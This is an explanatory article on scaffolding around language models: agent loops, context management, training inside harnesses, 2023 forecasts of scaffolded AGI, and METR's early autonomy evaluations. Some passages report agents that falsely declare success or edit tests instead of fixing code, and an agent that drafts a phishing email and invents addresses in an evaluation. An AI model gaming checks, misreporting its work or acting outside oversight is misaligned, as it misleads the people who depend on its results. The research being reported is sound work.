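# How far scaffolding can take language models, and how soon it was expected to lead to general AI

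## What is scaffolding, and how does it turn a language model into an agent?

A large language model is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file, run a program or remember earlier conversations. Scaffolding is software around the model that adds these abilities. It calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, keeps records and feeds the results back in. It does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. An agent is a model together with a scaffold that lets it act towards a goal over many steps. AutoGPT and BabyAGI made the idea famous in spring 2023, and coding products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now rely on it.

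AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI safety, calls the term fuzzy but describes a scaffold as any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine, the way a larger program calls a small one for a result. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) similarly treats the model as a learned function from a context to an output. The scaffold determines what goes into the context and what happens to the output.

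Newer papers mostly call scaffolding a "harness". Some authors reserve "scaffold" for what a developer assembles beforehand, such as the instructions and the tool list, and "harness" for the program that runs it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that working systems keep rebuilding those instructions and tool lists during the run, which makes the distinction hard to maintain. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives a stricter definition than AISafety.info's, requiring software to run a loop, give the model tools, manage its context, and include at least one control that doesn't rely on the model following instructions. A script that chains two prompts together meets AISafety.info's definition but not de Macedo's.

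### One pass through the loop

Suppose a date library fails its test for 29 February, and a programmer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside OpenAI's Codex, which would handle the request roughly as follows.

The scaffold first builds a prompt. The prompt starts with general instructions, a machine-readable list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the current directory, and it ends with the programmer's sentence. The scaffold then sends the prompt to the model.

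The reply is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. Here it is a request to run the test suite. The request is just text, so nothing happens until the scaffold reads it and runs the command. The result is an error showing that the function returned 1 March. The scaffold appends the request and the error to the prompt and calls the model again. The next three replies are requests to read the source file, edit the line that counts the days in February, and run the tests again. The tests now pass. The scaffold appends that result too, and the fifth reply contains no tool call, only a message that the bug is gone. Codex stops when it receives such a message and returns control to the programmer.

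The model kept nothing between those five calls, so the error message was still available at the end only because the scaffold sent the whole history each time. The total text sent this way grows with the square of the conversation's length. This adds computation, although Bolin explains that the provider can reuse earlier work when each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. Real runs are also far longer than five calls. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected successful bug fixes from a 122-billion-parameter model, and the average run contained 51 model replies, with more than 200 in some.

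The stopping rule is a weak point because a loop that ends when the model stops requesting tools can end on a false report of success. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of models across several scaffolds, traces many of the remaining failures to this last step, where agents accept their own checks as proof that the task is complete. In the leap-year case, the model might have edited the test instead of fixing the function. A scaffold can guard against that by restoring the original test file and running it before accepting the answer.

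### The parts of a scaffold

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) divides a scaffold's work into six responsibilities: observation, context, control, action, stored state and verification. In practice, scaffolds tend to use the same few mechanisms.

Tools are the most basic part of a scaffold. The scaffold puts each tool's name, description and argument format in the prompt, and runs the tool's code when the model's output calls for it. The scaffold in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has tools for reading, writing and searching files, running shell commands, searching the web, and starting and stopping other agents. Scaffolds usually run such tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a bad command can do.

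A scaffold must manage context constantly because every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text, including both prompt and reply, that it can handle in one call. A long run will overflow this window, so scaffolds usually use compaction, replacing the history with a shorter version once it passes some threshold. Anything the shorter version omits is lost unless the scaffold has stored it elsewhere, so many scaffolds also keep a memory outside the window, in text files, searchable logs or a database. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) even defines a harness as a context-management system meant to give the model everything useful at each step and nothing misleading. That definition probably understates the role of sandboxes and permission checks, but plans, memories and tool results do all reach the model as text in the next prompt.

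The scaffolding for planning can be simple. Codex has a tool that updates a written task plan, and the plan affects later steps because it stays in the context. More complex designs make separate calls for planning, execution and verification, sometimes to different models.

A subagent is an agent that the main agent starts to do part of the work, usually with a fresh context. It might search forty files for other date bugs and return one paragraph, so the forty files don't fill the main agent's context window. But the subagent works only from the message that started it, so it does the task badly if that message is poor.

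Because a model's output varies from run to run, a scaffold can also attempt the same task several times and keep one attempt. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). The scaffold must then identify a successful attempt, which is easy with a reliable test but otherwise depends on a vote or another model's judgement. Pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, ignores the difficulty of making this choice.

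Self-checking ranges from running existing tests to making a second model call that reviews the output of the first. The value of a check depends heavily on how independent it is of the work. For example, a test the programmer wrote last year is better evidence that a fix works than one the model just wrote to fit that fix.

### Where scaffolding ends and training begins

Scaffolding leaves a model's weights unchanged, while training methods such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change them. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples. Reinforcement learning scores the model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AISafety.info also excludes activation steering from scaffolding, because it alters a network's internal signals while it runs. As a practical test, software is scaffolding if deleting it leaves the same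 model with the same weights.

The definition is clear enough, but it is often hard to tell whether a particular ability comes from the scaffold or the model. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning inside a scaffold, sometimes the same one that customers will use, and the weights adapt to its tools and conventions. Training can also supply part of a skill that once came from the scaffold's instructions. Compaction in Codex, for example, was at first a summarising prompt that the user triggered by hand. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2025) announced the company's first model natively trained to work across several context windows through compaction.

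Xu and colleagues trained copies of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, inside four coding scaffolds, without altering the scaffolds. They then tested each copy in its training scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs from GitHub with tests to check the fixes.

| Scaffold | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% |
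| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% |

Before training, the model scored 30.8 percentage points higher with Qwen Code than with Codex. After training, the gap was 8.8 points even though Codex itself had not changed, so the first gap was a poor measure of Codex's quality. Xu and colleagues attribute the low starting score with Codex to its unfamiliar way of calling tools and submitting fixes. Training barely improved the score with Qwen Code, the model's native scaffold, because the model was already suited to it.

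That fit can break when the scaffold changes slightly. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a coding model, warns that a model trained in a single scaffold may depend on how that scaffold orders the history or when it prompts the model to reflect. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) measured a similar effect in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on simple web tasks, then reversed the order of the fields in the page description. Success fell from 85.0% to 19.2%, even though the contents, the available actions and the best choices stayed the same. Showing the menu of actions as a list did no harm (86.0%), so it is hard to predict which changes will matter.

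Mu and colleagues use the identity J = C − M, where J is the score that a given model achieves in a given scaffold. The ceiling, C, is the best score that any model could achieve there. The mismatch, M, is what this model loses by departing from the best choices, added up over the situations it reaches. Scores can be negative because they include a penalty for straying from a reference model. When the fields changed order, M rose from 0.015 to 0.484 and J fell from 0.423 to −0.046. That puts the ceiling at 0.438 both times, so the entire drop in score came from the model making worse choices within the scaffold.

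Training a model within a fixed scaffold changes only the mismatch, whereas a new scaffold can change both the ceiling and the mismatch. Testing a new scaffold with a frozen model reveals only the difference between the two. When Mu and colleagues added an action that performs two clicks at once, the ceiling rose slightly but the mismatch rose about ten times as much, so the trained model did worse. After further training with the new action, the model beat both its earlier self and a copy that had received the same amount of extra training in the old scaffold. A developer who had relied on the frozen test would therefore have rejected the better scaffold.

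This makes it hard to tell how much of a commercial agent's performance comes from the design of its scaffold. If a company's model does better in the company's own scaffold than in a rival's, the scaffold may be better designed, or the model may simply have been trained to use it. Outsiders usually cannot retrain the model to find out. It is less clear how much this training matters for the strongest models, because the clearest evidence comes from very small ones. Developers can reduce the effect by varying the scaffold during training. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained across many scaffold configurations outperformed models trained in a single one, including in OpenClaw, a scaffold not used in their training.

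### General AI, time horizons and two separate questions

Much of the early interest in scaffolding came from the idea that it might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Some authors define AGI as matching an ordinary professional, others as matching the best expert in every field, and some include physical work. LessWrong's *Language model cognitive architecture*, a reference page on a forum that discusses AI risk, describes scaffolded models as a likely candidate for the first AGIs that are "agentic, self-aware and self-improving", which goes well beyond competence at work. Forecasts of AGI that are ten years apart may differ partly because they use different definitions.

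The time horizon is easier to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed with a stated reliability, usually 50%. For most tasks METR pays skilled people to do the work and times them. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

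p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t)).

The constants a and b come from the fit, and the 50% horizon is the t at which a = b log t.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human times are based on a capable newcomer rather than someone who knows the project.

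Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

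A time horizon also measures an agent rather than a bare model. Before each evaluation, METR chooses a scaffold for the model and adjusts it to remove spurious failures. A rising horizon is therefore evidence about how capable the model and scaffold have become together. How much the scaffold contributes is a separate question, though people often use evidence about one to answer the other.

The bug-fixing tests above belong to SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks whose leaderboards show the difference. The original leaderboard accepts any system, from a plain loop to a design that makes many attempts and reviews them, so a high score could come from the model, the scaffold or both. The Bash Only leaderboard makes models comparable by giving them all the same minimal scaffold, a shell and a simple loop. Measuring the scaffold's effect requires keeping the model fixed and varying the scaffold.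 *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) does this with tasks such as cleaning, heating and cooling objects. Without further training, GPT-5 Mini completed 28.1% of the tasks with the lowest of three grades of scaffold and 68.3% with the highest.

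## What did people expect from scaffolding in 2023, and how soon?

AutoGPT and BabyAGI, small programs that called a language model in a loop, appeared in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Most of the forecasts that followed came from blog posts and forum comments, some written only days after the programs appeared, so forecasters had little evidence beyond prototypes that barely worked.

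### How the two programs worked

Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, described the design behind BabyAGI on 28 March 2023. The user supplies an objective, such as comparing electric bicycles under $2,000, and a first task, typically to draw up a list of tasks. One call to the model carries out the task at the top of the list. The scaffold saves the result in a vector database, which represents text as lists of numbers so that a program can find passages with similar meanings. A second call uses the result to propose new tasks, a third sorts the list by priority, and the loop starts again. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, wrote in an early assessment, *On AutoGPT* (2023), that Nakajima had the idea and got GPT-4 to write the code and the paper about it.

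AutoGPT, by the game designer Toran Bruce Richards, also had the model create, rank and carry out its own tasks. It added access to the web and other software through plug-ins, and it too kept a memory outside the prompt. According to a commenter on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (Herd, 2023), a LessWrong post, the scaffold searched its stored text for passages related to the current situation and pasted up to 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of them into the prompt. The commenter suspected that this made the agent more erratic, because a poor match could drown out the original instructions.

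Mowshowitz compared the design to a recursive function, a piece of code that calls itself on smaller problems. The agent splits a job into subtasks, and splits those again, until each piece is small enough for the model to do directly. If the model becomes reliable on bigger pieces, or the scaffold gets better at identifying which pieces the model can handle, the agent may suddenly be able to complete whole jobs. He therefore thought it reasonable to expect several large jumps in capability as the parts improved.

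### A popular program with few results

AutoGPT quickly became the number one project on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. People built tools for it, including a connection to a bitcoin wallet. Mowshowitz looked for accomplishments and found almost none. Some users reported that it did market research faster than they could by prompting GPT-4 themselves. Otherwise it strayed off task, got stuck in loops or left work half finished, and most of its successes were things GPT-4 could do without it.

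The discussion under Herd's post contains similar reports. One person had spent several days with both programs and couldn't get them to write blog posts from a list, or chapters from an outline, without drifting off the subject, though the same model had seemed coherent in ordinary chats. The commenter concluded that the human's constant hints and corrections in those chats had helped more than anyone noticed. Another had watched AutoGPT for hours as if it were a television show, and thought that seeing it go off track was part of the fun.

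Someone also gave AutoGPT the goal of destroying humanity and called the result ChaosGPT. Herd thought it was too stupid to get very far, but wrote that it gave him his first visceral fear of AGI. He was afraid of what would come next, because these programs had taken only days to build and he expected every better model or scaffold to make them more capable.

### Herd's argument for gains that reinforce one another

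Seth Herd, who had spent about twenty years studying how the brain controls its own thinking, made the most detailed case that scaffolds would improve quickly. He published ten short points in early April 2023 and a longer argument on 18 April.

The longer argument starts from a distinction in psychology between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Herd thought GPT-4 was better than a human at automatic thinking but lacked executive function, the abilities people use to direct their thoughts, such as choosing a goal, noticing a mistake or dropping an approach that isn't working. In an ordinary chat, the human user does all of this. A scaffold can do some of it by making more calls to the same model, with one call to split the goal into subgoals and another to judge whether a subgoal is complete. To keep AutoGPT from getting stuck in loops, Herd suggested adding a call to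 check whether its recent steps looked repetitive.

The second addition is episodic memory, the memory of particular events. AutoGPT's search through stored text was a crude version of this. Herd thought better retrieval would bring relevant experience into the prompt and keep irrelevant text out, which mattered because GPT-4 seemed to do better with short, relevant prompts.

He expected these additions to strengthen one another. For example, if an agent fails to order a hairbrush online, an extra call to the model can identify the step that caused the trouble. The scaffold can then use that answer to search memory for earlier orders from similar websites, or for times when hairbrushes went by another name. Neither the extra call nor the memory would help as much alone. If other additions combine in the same way, capability could grow faster than their separate effects would suggest.

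Finally, Herd expected individuals and small companies to contribute alongside the large laboratories, because training a leading model takes enormous computing resources, while anyone with access to GPT-4 could rewrite a scaffold's prompts in an afternoon. One participant in the discussion guessed that thousands of programmers were already working on such agents and that the number would reach a hundred thousand within a month.

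Herd was less definite about dates. His first post predicted an internet full of bots "thinking" up things to do, and doing them, within a year. In the longer version he expected no long delays, but said that highly functional agents would take more than weeks and that it was very hard to say how long. He doubted that these additions would be enough to turn the models of the day into AI that could threaten humanity. He warned that the cost of so many calls might slow the work, or that larger models might overtake the approach. When a critic said that no improvement to AutoGPT would turn GPT-4 into a dangerous human-level AI, Herd agreed, and asked what the same improvements would do with GPT-6. About a year later he conceded that useful agents were harder to build than they had first seemed.

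The weakest part of the case is the claim that the gains would compound. There was evidence for some individual parts. Researchers had already shown, for instance, that prompting a model to criticise and then revise its answer could improve results a good deal. But nobody had measured several such functions working together over a long task, and each one was another call to the same fallible model. The finding that earlier results had depended so heavily on human corrections supports Herd's diagnosis that executive function was missing. It is also a reason to doubt the remedy, since GPT-4 would now have to catch its own mistakes.

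### Natural-language computers and the problem of errors

Beren Millidge, in *Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers* (2023), reached a similar view from computer science. He compared the model to a computer's processor, the prompt to its working memory, and an external database to its disk. Each call to the model is one operation, performed on text instead of numbers. On this view, AutoGPT was an early program for a new kind of computer, and people could expect to develop better programs for it and eventually programming languages.

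Millidge's forecast, published on 12 April 2023, depended on the language model as much as on the scaffolding around it. He predicted that models would improve exponentially for at least the next few years, and probably for longer. He thought developers would reach the limit of feasible spending on a single training run, roughly $10 billion, within five to ten years. Progress would then depend on better hardware and more efficient use of data and parameters.

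One weakness of the analogy is that language models often make mistakes, while processors almost never do. In *Scaffolded LLMs*, a LessWrong post of 16 June, Fowler (2023) considered whether checking the models' output could solve this. Threshold theorems in quantum computing show that engineers can build an accurate circuit from unreliable parts, with only a modest increase in size, if each part's error rate is low enough. If something similar holds for scaffolds, unreliable calls need not be much of an obstacle. However, those theorems usually assume that errors occur at random, and calls to similar models tend to go wrong in the same places.

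Suppose three calls answer the same yes-or-no question, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the scaffold takes the majority answer. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If the three calls always fail together, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, so the extra calls don't help. Fowler didn't know which case was closer to the truth, and pointed out that there was no theory of scaffolded models on which to base firm expectations.

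### Mowshowitz's forecasts and the agent overhang

Mowshowitz separated the near term from the longer term more carefully than most. He predicted that at first AutoGPT and similar agents would remain severely limited and deserve to be called "overhyped", and that improvements would not lead to a string of major accomplishments or major incidents. The useful agents would be narrower and less automatic than AutoGPT, working through bounded tasks with known subtasks and with a lot of manual checking. He guessed that economically important effects would begin roughly when agents had access to a model like GPT-4.5, or in about a year if such a model took a long time to arrive. He expected agents built on GPT-5 to be scarier and much more robust.

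He also expected scaffolds to improve a lot even if models did not. Memory, planning, plug-ins and user interfaces were poor, and he thought agents would be much better in two weeks. By tinkering, people would soon learn what was hard for the model itself and "which things only require the right scaffolding". But he was highly uncertain how far this progress would go, and expected to change his mind about much of it by the end of May. His boldest dated prediction was that by the end of 2023 people would have released agents onto the internet with no way to control them or shut them down.

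Mowshowitz nevertheless welcomed AutoGPT because of what he called an agent overhang, meaning capability that a model already has but nobody has drawn out. He would have preferred that people leave language models as tools that answered questions, but he thought they were plainly going to wrap code around any model they could reach. If everyone had waited until a far stronger model arrived, the first decent scaffold would have suddenly turned it into a highly capable agent, with no weaker agents to learn from. If people instead build agents out of each model as it appears, the agents become dangerous gradually, and early failures serve as warnings while there is still time to correct course.

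This argument assumes that someone is bound to add the scaffold sooner or later, and that the scaffold will add a lot. ChaosGPT was decent evidence for the first assumption. The second was unproven in April 2023, and if it is false, there is little overhang to remove. Work that removes an overhang also teaches people to build better agents, however, which may bring AGI sooner. In the discussion under Fowler's post, Fowler recalled seeing the BabyAGI diagram, thinking it might lead to very powerful systems, and wishing nobody had thought of it. Herd replied that the idea was probably too obvious to miss.

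A commenter on Herd's post gave a more practical reason for relief, which was that OpenAI could stop an agent that relied on its servers by cutting off access. The first serious accident would therefore probably be survivable, and might frighten governments into acting. The same would not hold for an agent running on a model that anyone could download.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, made a related argument that summer for sharing information about what language models and agents could do. He accepted that sharing it might increase investment in agents, but still thought it was good for safety on balance. He argued that agents that work through readable steps are easier to oversee, and that neglecting them would leave room for a sudden jump in capabilities later.

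Safety also partly motivated Conjecture, a London AI company that AISafety.info mentions as pursuing scaffolding as an alternative to ever larger models. Its plan, cognitive emulation, was to build systems that reason in steps people can follow and depend as little as possible on the unpredictable properties of the models inside them. Conjecture thought this approach might reach AGI and would be safer than scaling, but we can infer little from that about how soon anyone expected it to work.

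### The claim that GPT-4 would be enough

The most explicit strong claim appeared in the comments under Fowler's post. Fowler had assumed, for the sake of discussion, that scaffolded models were a plausible and likely path to AGI, and called this a "very strong assumption". When a reader objected that scaffolding alone was unlikely to be enough, Fowler gave a probability of perhaps 5–25% that better scaffolding could produce general intelligence, or at least a self-improving system that would eventually lead to it. Fowler had in mind something far more complex than AutoGPT, with many interacting parts. The reader agreed that scaffolds could go a long way, but would have been very surprised if GPT-4 was a good enough model to build on.

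A commenter then publicly predicted, with more than 50% confidence, that GPT-4 would suffice for about human-level AGI with the proper scaffolding. The commenter gave no deadline, no definition of "human level" and no supporting argument. This makes the prediction almost impossible to refute, since somebody could always build a better scaffold for GPT-4. Developers have long since moved on to newer models, so nobody is likely to test it seriously.

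Others had similar hopes for the next model. On 27 March 2023 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen repeated a rumour on Twitter that OpenAI expected GPT-5 to reach AGI, but made clear that this was not the consensus there. To explain how a chatbot could do that, Chen pointed to an experiment with a self-generated task list, essentially the BabyAGI loop, and suggested running it with GPT-5 and plug-ins. The loop would let the system act, but most of the intelligence would come from GPT-5, which did not yet exist.

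Some of the apparent disagreement was about what "AGI" meant. One commenter on Herd's post had read about a GPT-4 agent that could search the internet, run code and synthesise chemicals in a robotic laboratory. The commenter compared it to a competent high-school student or a first-year chemistry student, and was no longer sure that it wasn't AGI. Herd thought GPT-4 met a loose definition of AGI, and coined a separate term for AI with a good chance of ending humanity. Someone who used "AGI" that loosely could expect it from GPT-4 without expecting anything like a machine that could replace a professional.

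### The sceptics

In *Why I am Not An AI Doomer* (2023), Sarah Constantin accepted that a powerful, goal-driven AGI was physically possible and would threaten humanity's existence, but she did not expect one in the 2020s, and probably not in the 2030s either. She considered AutoGPT at best a poor imitation of an agent, because an agent needs a causal model of the world to work out the consequences of different actions. She thought an agent also needs goals that survive a change in how it understands the world. A person who wants to keep a river healthy can go on wanting that after learning that the river is an ecosystem of microbes, but Constantin saw nothing in existing systems that could do the equivalent. She also thought the financial incentives to solve these problems were fairly weak.

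Mowshowitz discussed Constantin's essay at length and wished he found it more convincing. He expected causal reasoning to come with better models of the world, since he couldn't see how a working world model could leave causation out. He thought scaffolds could eventually supply stable goals, at least to the degree that humans have them, after years of tinkering by many people. He was sure she was wrong about incentives, because a working agent would be enormously valuable. He adopted her idea that people spend much of their lives on a kind of autopilot and only sometimes really think. A scaffolded model that could manage only the autopilot part would not be AGI, but it could still do a large share of paid work, so agents could matter a great deal to the economy even if Constantin was right about AGI.

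A commenter on Herd's post, apparently the alignment writer Thane Ruthenis, raised a different objection and found AutoGPT reassuring. The commenter argued that if GPT-4 had the raw ability to navigate the world, even a crude loop should have revealed it, because a general intelligence would notice the opportunity the loop offered and adapt to make it work. GPT-4 had not done so, which suggested to the commenter that the problem lay in the model and that better scaffolds would not fix it. The commenter allowed that GPT-5 or a cleverer design might succeed, and joked about having to eat a lot of crow if some absurdly simple trick made AutoGPT take off the following month.

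The main question is how much the details of a scaffold matter, and another participant had some experience of this from running Dungeons & Dragons games with language models. With no scaffold, the game went well until the model forgot how it had begun. Summarising the conversation whenever it filled the context window helped a lot, and having a second model continuously prune the history worked more smoothly still. Somebody playing a game also sees within minutes that a design is failing, whereas AutoGPT's developers added features and hoped they would help. GPT-5 Mini's scores on household tasks also varied widely between scaffolds, which suggests that the details matter. So the failure of one crude loop was weak evidence against scaffolds in general. But the sceptic's main claim was only that no scaffold would turn GPT-4 into an AGI, and a better score on household tasks does not contradict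 that.

Ruthenis later added that a scaffold capable of turning a language model into a general intelligence would probably need too much computation to be practical, and that designing it would be a hard scientific problem. He expected developers to reach AGI sooner by experimenting with new kinds of neural network. He called this a hunch, based partly on AutoGPT's repeated failures.

The other main doubt was about training. *Process vs. Product*, an essay on the blog *Am I Stronger Yet?*, argues that models of the GPT-4 generation were badly suited to exploratory work because they had learned from finished products, such as books, and not from the months of writing and editing that produced them. In a November 2023 LessWrong discussion of AI timelines, a critic applied the same reasoning to scaffolds. The critic considered database retrieval and AutoGPT-style loops rigid, hand-written workarounds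 of a kind that tends to fail in messy situations, and saw no reason to believe they could get a model through a week-long project. Because there was no large supply of training data showing people thinking for days at a time, the critic expected no usable solution by 2027, but was much less sure about 2030.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster then working at OpenAI, disagreed. He thought a few years of tinkering might make the supposed workarounds good enough, and he expected significant progress on memory and exploratory work within one to three years. His median date for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs was 2027. But he said current models lost track of long tasks because nobody had trained them to do such tasks, and he expected laboratories to change that. So even this short forecast depended on training as well as scaffolding. A commenter on Herd's post had similarly suggested in the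 spring that AutoGPT would work much better with a model trained for the purpose.

The critic and Kokotajlo also tried to find something to bet on. The critic preferred to bet on whether an AI could complete 80% of real programming tasks that would take a skilled engineer a given amount of time. This test is similar to METR's later time horizon but requires a higher success rate.

### Did people think progress would be "almost trivial"?

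According to AISafety.info, some people at first believed that progress in scaffolding would be much faster than it was, "almost trivial", and would rapidly improve language models, perhaps even to AGI. The only source it cites, in a footnote, is *On AutoGPT*.

That post supports the summary only in part. Mowshowitz thought some individual faults, such as AutoGPT's loops, would be easy to fix. He expected rapid improvement and mentioned agents built on GPT-4 or a later model as a potential path to AGI. But he never called progress as a whole trivial. He predicted severe limits in the short term, expected the important effects to come from better models, and contrasted what one person could do in a day with what the whole internet might work out over years. Herd is a somewhat better source for the optimism. He wrote that useful multi-step planning was easier to build than he had thought, and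 he expected agents to gain one missing feature, a way to ask a human for help, within about a week. But he also expected AGI to come through better models.

The main predictions differ a good deal in what they required:

| Author | Date in 2023 | Expectation | Confidence and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herd | April | Much greater effective intelligence; bots all over the internet within a year | Gains "very likely"; AGI would need better models |
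| Mowshowitz | April | Little at first, then economic effects | GPT-4.5-class model, or about a year; very uncertain |
| Constantin | April | No agentic AGI in the 2020s, and probably none in the 2030s | Requires causal reasoning and stable goals |
| Commenter on Herd's post, apparently Ruthenis | April | No scaffold turns GPT-4 into AGI | Less sure about GPT-5 and later |
| Fowler | June | Better scaffolds produce AGI or a system that leads to it | 5–25%; no deadline |
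| Commenter on Fowler's post | June or later | GPT-4 suffices for about human-level AGI | Above 50%; no deadline |
| Critic in the timelines discussion | November | No scaffold that handles week-long projects by 2027 | Less sure about 2030 |

Only one of these people gave better than even odds that scaffolding would get GPT-4 to AGI. Several supported the weaker view that scaffolds would add a lot and would be part of whatever system eventually reached AGI, and there were some careful arguments for it. The sample is small and comes mostly from one forum whose members worry about AI risk, so it cannot show what share of researchers or programmers agreed. AutoGPT's popularity on GitHub doesn't show this either, since people tried it for fun, for business and out of curiosity.

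People may also have been more optimistic than the written record shows. Several participants in the discussion under Herd's post had expected people to turn language models into agents, and some, including Herd, had kept quiet for fear of speeding up the work. But in June both Herd and Fowler were surprised by how little attention AI safety researchers were paying to scaffolded agents, which suggests that most of those researchers didn't think a little clever prompting would be enough to reach AGI.

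## Why did the first agents fall short, and what made later ones work?

In 2023, people complained that AutoGPT got stuck in loops, got distracted and left work unfinished, but these complaints were mostly anecdotes and did not establish why it failed. In *Why don't we currently have AI agents?*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant thought "the AI isn't smart enough and trips up a lot", but had never seen a detailed account of where or why it trips up. METR, formerly ARC Evals, published something close to this in December 2023.

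### METR's test of four agents

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues studied how close agents were to surviving without human help, which would mean earning money, buying computing power and installing copies of themselves on new machines. They ran four agents once on each of twelve tasks that they considered easier than surviving this way.

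GPT-4-simple had a minimal scaffold that let the model run shell commands and write down its reasoning. When the context window filled up, the scaffold dropped the oldest actions. GPT-4-delegate could also start subagents and use a text-based web browser. The third agent used nearly the same scaffold with a pre-release version of GPT-4, and the fourth used Anthropic's Claude 1.3. A human overseer watched for dangerous actions, sometimes faking their results, and rewrote the model's text when it refused a task, but otherwise generally left the agents to work on their own.

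Every agent found a password in a file system. Two worked out how to make a phone call through an online service, two looked up the number of valid votes in Austria's 2022 presidential election, and one listed the ten most-read articles on the BBC's website. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included setting up a bitcoin wallet, counting the dogs in a picture and installing a language model on a rented server. In total, the agents had nine complete successes, three partial ones and 36 failures.

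The agents often had a plausible plan and carried out many of its steps, but then got stuck on some difficulty. In one run, Kinniment and colleagues asked GPT-4-delegate to obtain a consenting student's Harvard password with a phishing email. When the agent delegated the background research, it didn't mention that the target was at Harvard, so it got information about someone else with the same name and drafted a personalised email about that person's work. It tried to copy the university's login page from its own summary of the page's code, and the imitation was completely unconvincing. It ignored the email account that the testers had provided and tried to register with a web host under a made-up address. A security check stopped it there, and at a second host it got stuck clicking the wrong part of the page. By then it had taken more than a hundred actions. A person would probably have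 caught the first mistake within a minute, but the agent kept building on it.

Other agents invented email addresses for employees they couldn't find, or blamed valid credentials for errors caused by bugs in their own code. One agent, asked to make sure its scaffold would restart after a crash, tested its script by trying to shut the scaffold down. This didn't endanger the agent, but only because the program on that machine was a dummy. For one of the four agents, more than half of the unfinished tasks ended in a loop. Kinniment and colleagues had set the models to always give their most likely output so that the runs would be repeatable. They warned that loops might depend on that setting, as well as on scaffolding and fine-tuning.

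Kinniment and colleagues number the agents in their results table instead of naming them, but from the descriptions, GPT-4-delegate appears to be the agent that completed the most tasks, four. If so, GPT-4-simple and the agent with the pre-release model each completed at most two, and the richer scaffold and the later version of the model would each have led to two or three more completed tasks. The sample is tiny, and METR had developed its browser on all or part of the BBC task. Still, OpenAI had fine-tuned the release version of GPT-4 to be more helpful and harmless, which has little to do with tasks involving bitcoin wallets or phone calls. Kinniment and colleagues therefore took the difference between the two versions' results as a possible sign that even unrelated fine-tuning could make agents more capable. They also thought scaffolds might improve rapidly, because few people had yet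 done serious research on them.

### How small errors add up

Long tasks are hard for an unreliable agent for a simple arithmetical reason. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the number of steps, H, at which the chance of success has fallen to a chosen level s:

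H = ln s / ln p.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 98% | 36% | 34 |
| 99% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

Raising the success rate on each step from 98% to 99% would look like a minor gain on a test of short questions, but it doubles the length of task an agent can manage. Going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies that length by ten. Agents could therefore go from nearly useless to useful without any sudden change in the model's performance on single steps.

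In 2024 the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken argued on a podcast that agents had disappointed because errors compound over many steps. A model that fails at 5% of steps will complete a 15-step task only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). They thought agents needed to be a couple of orders of magnitude more reliable before they could complete long chains of subtasks, and that further scaling might make them that reliable.

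### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a single mistake makes the whole task fail, but real agents can recover from many mistakes. Suppose an agent makes an error on 2% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them. Its effective failure rate is then 0.2% per step, and its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 36% to 90%. Coding agents often have this advantage, because a failing test can reveal a bad edit within seconds.

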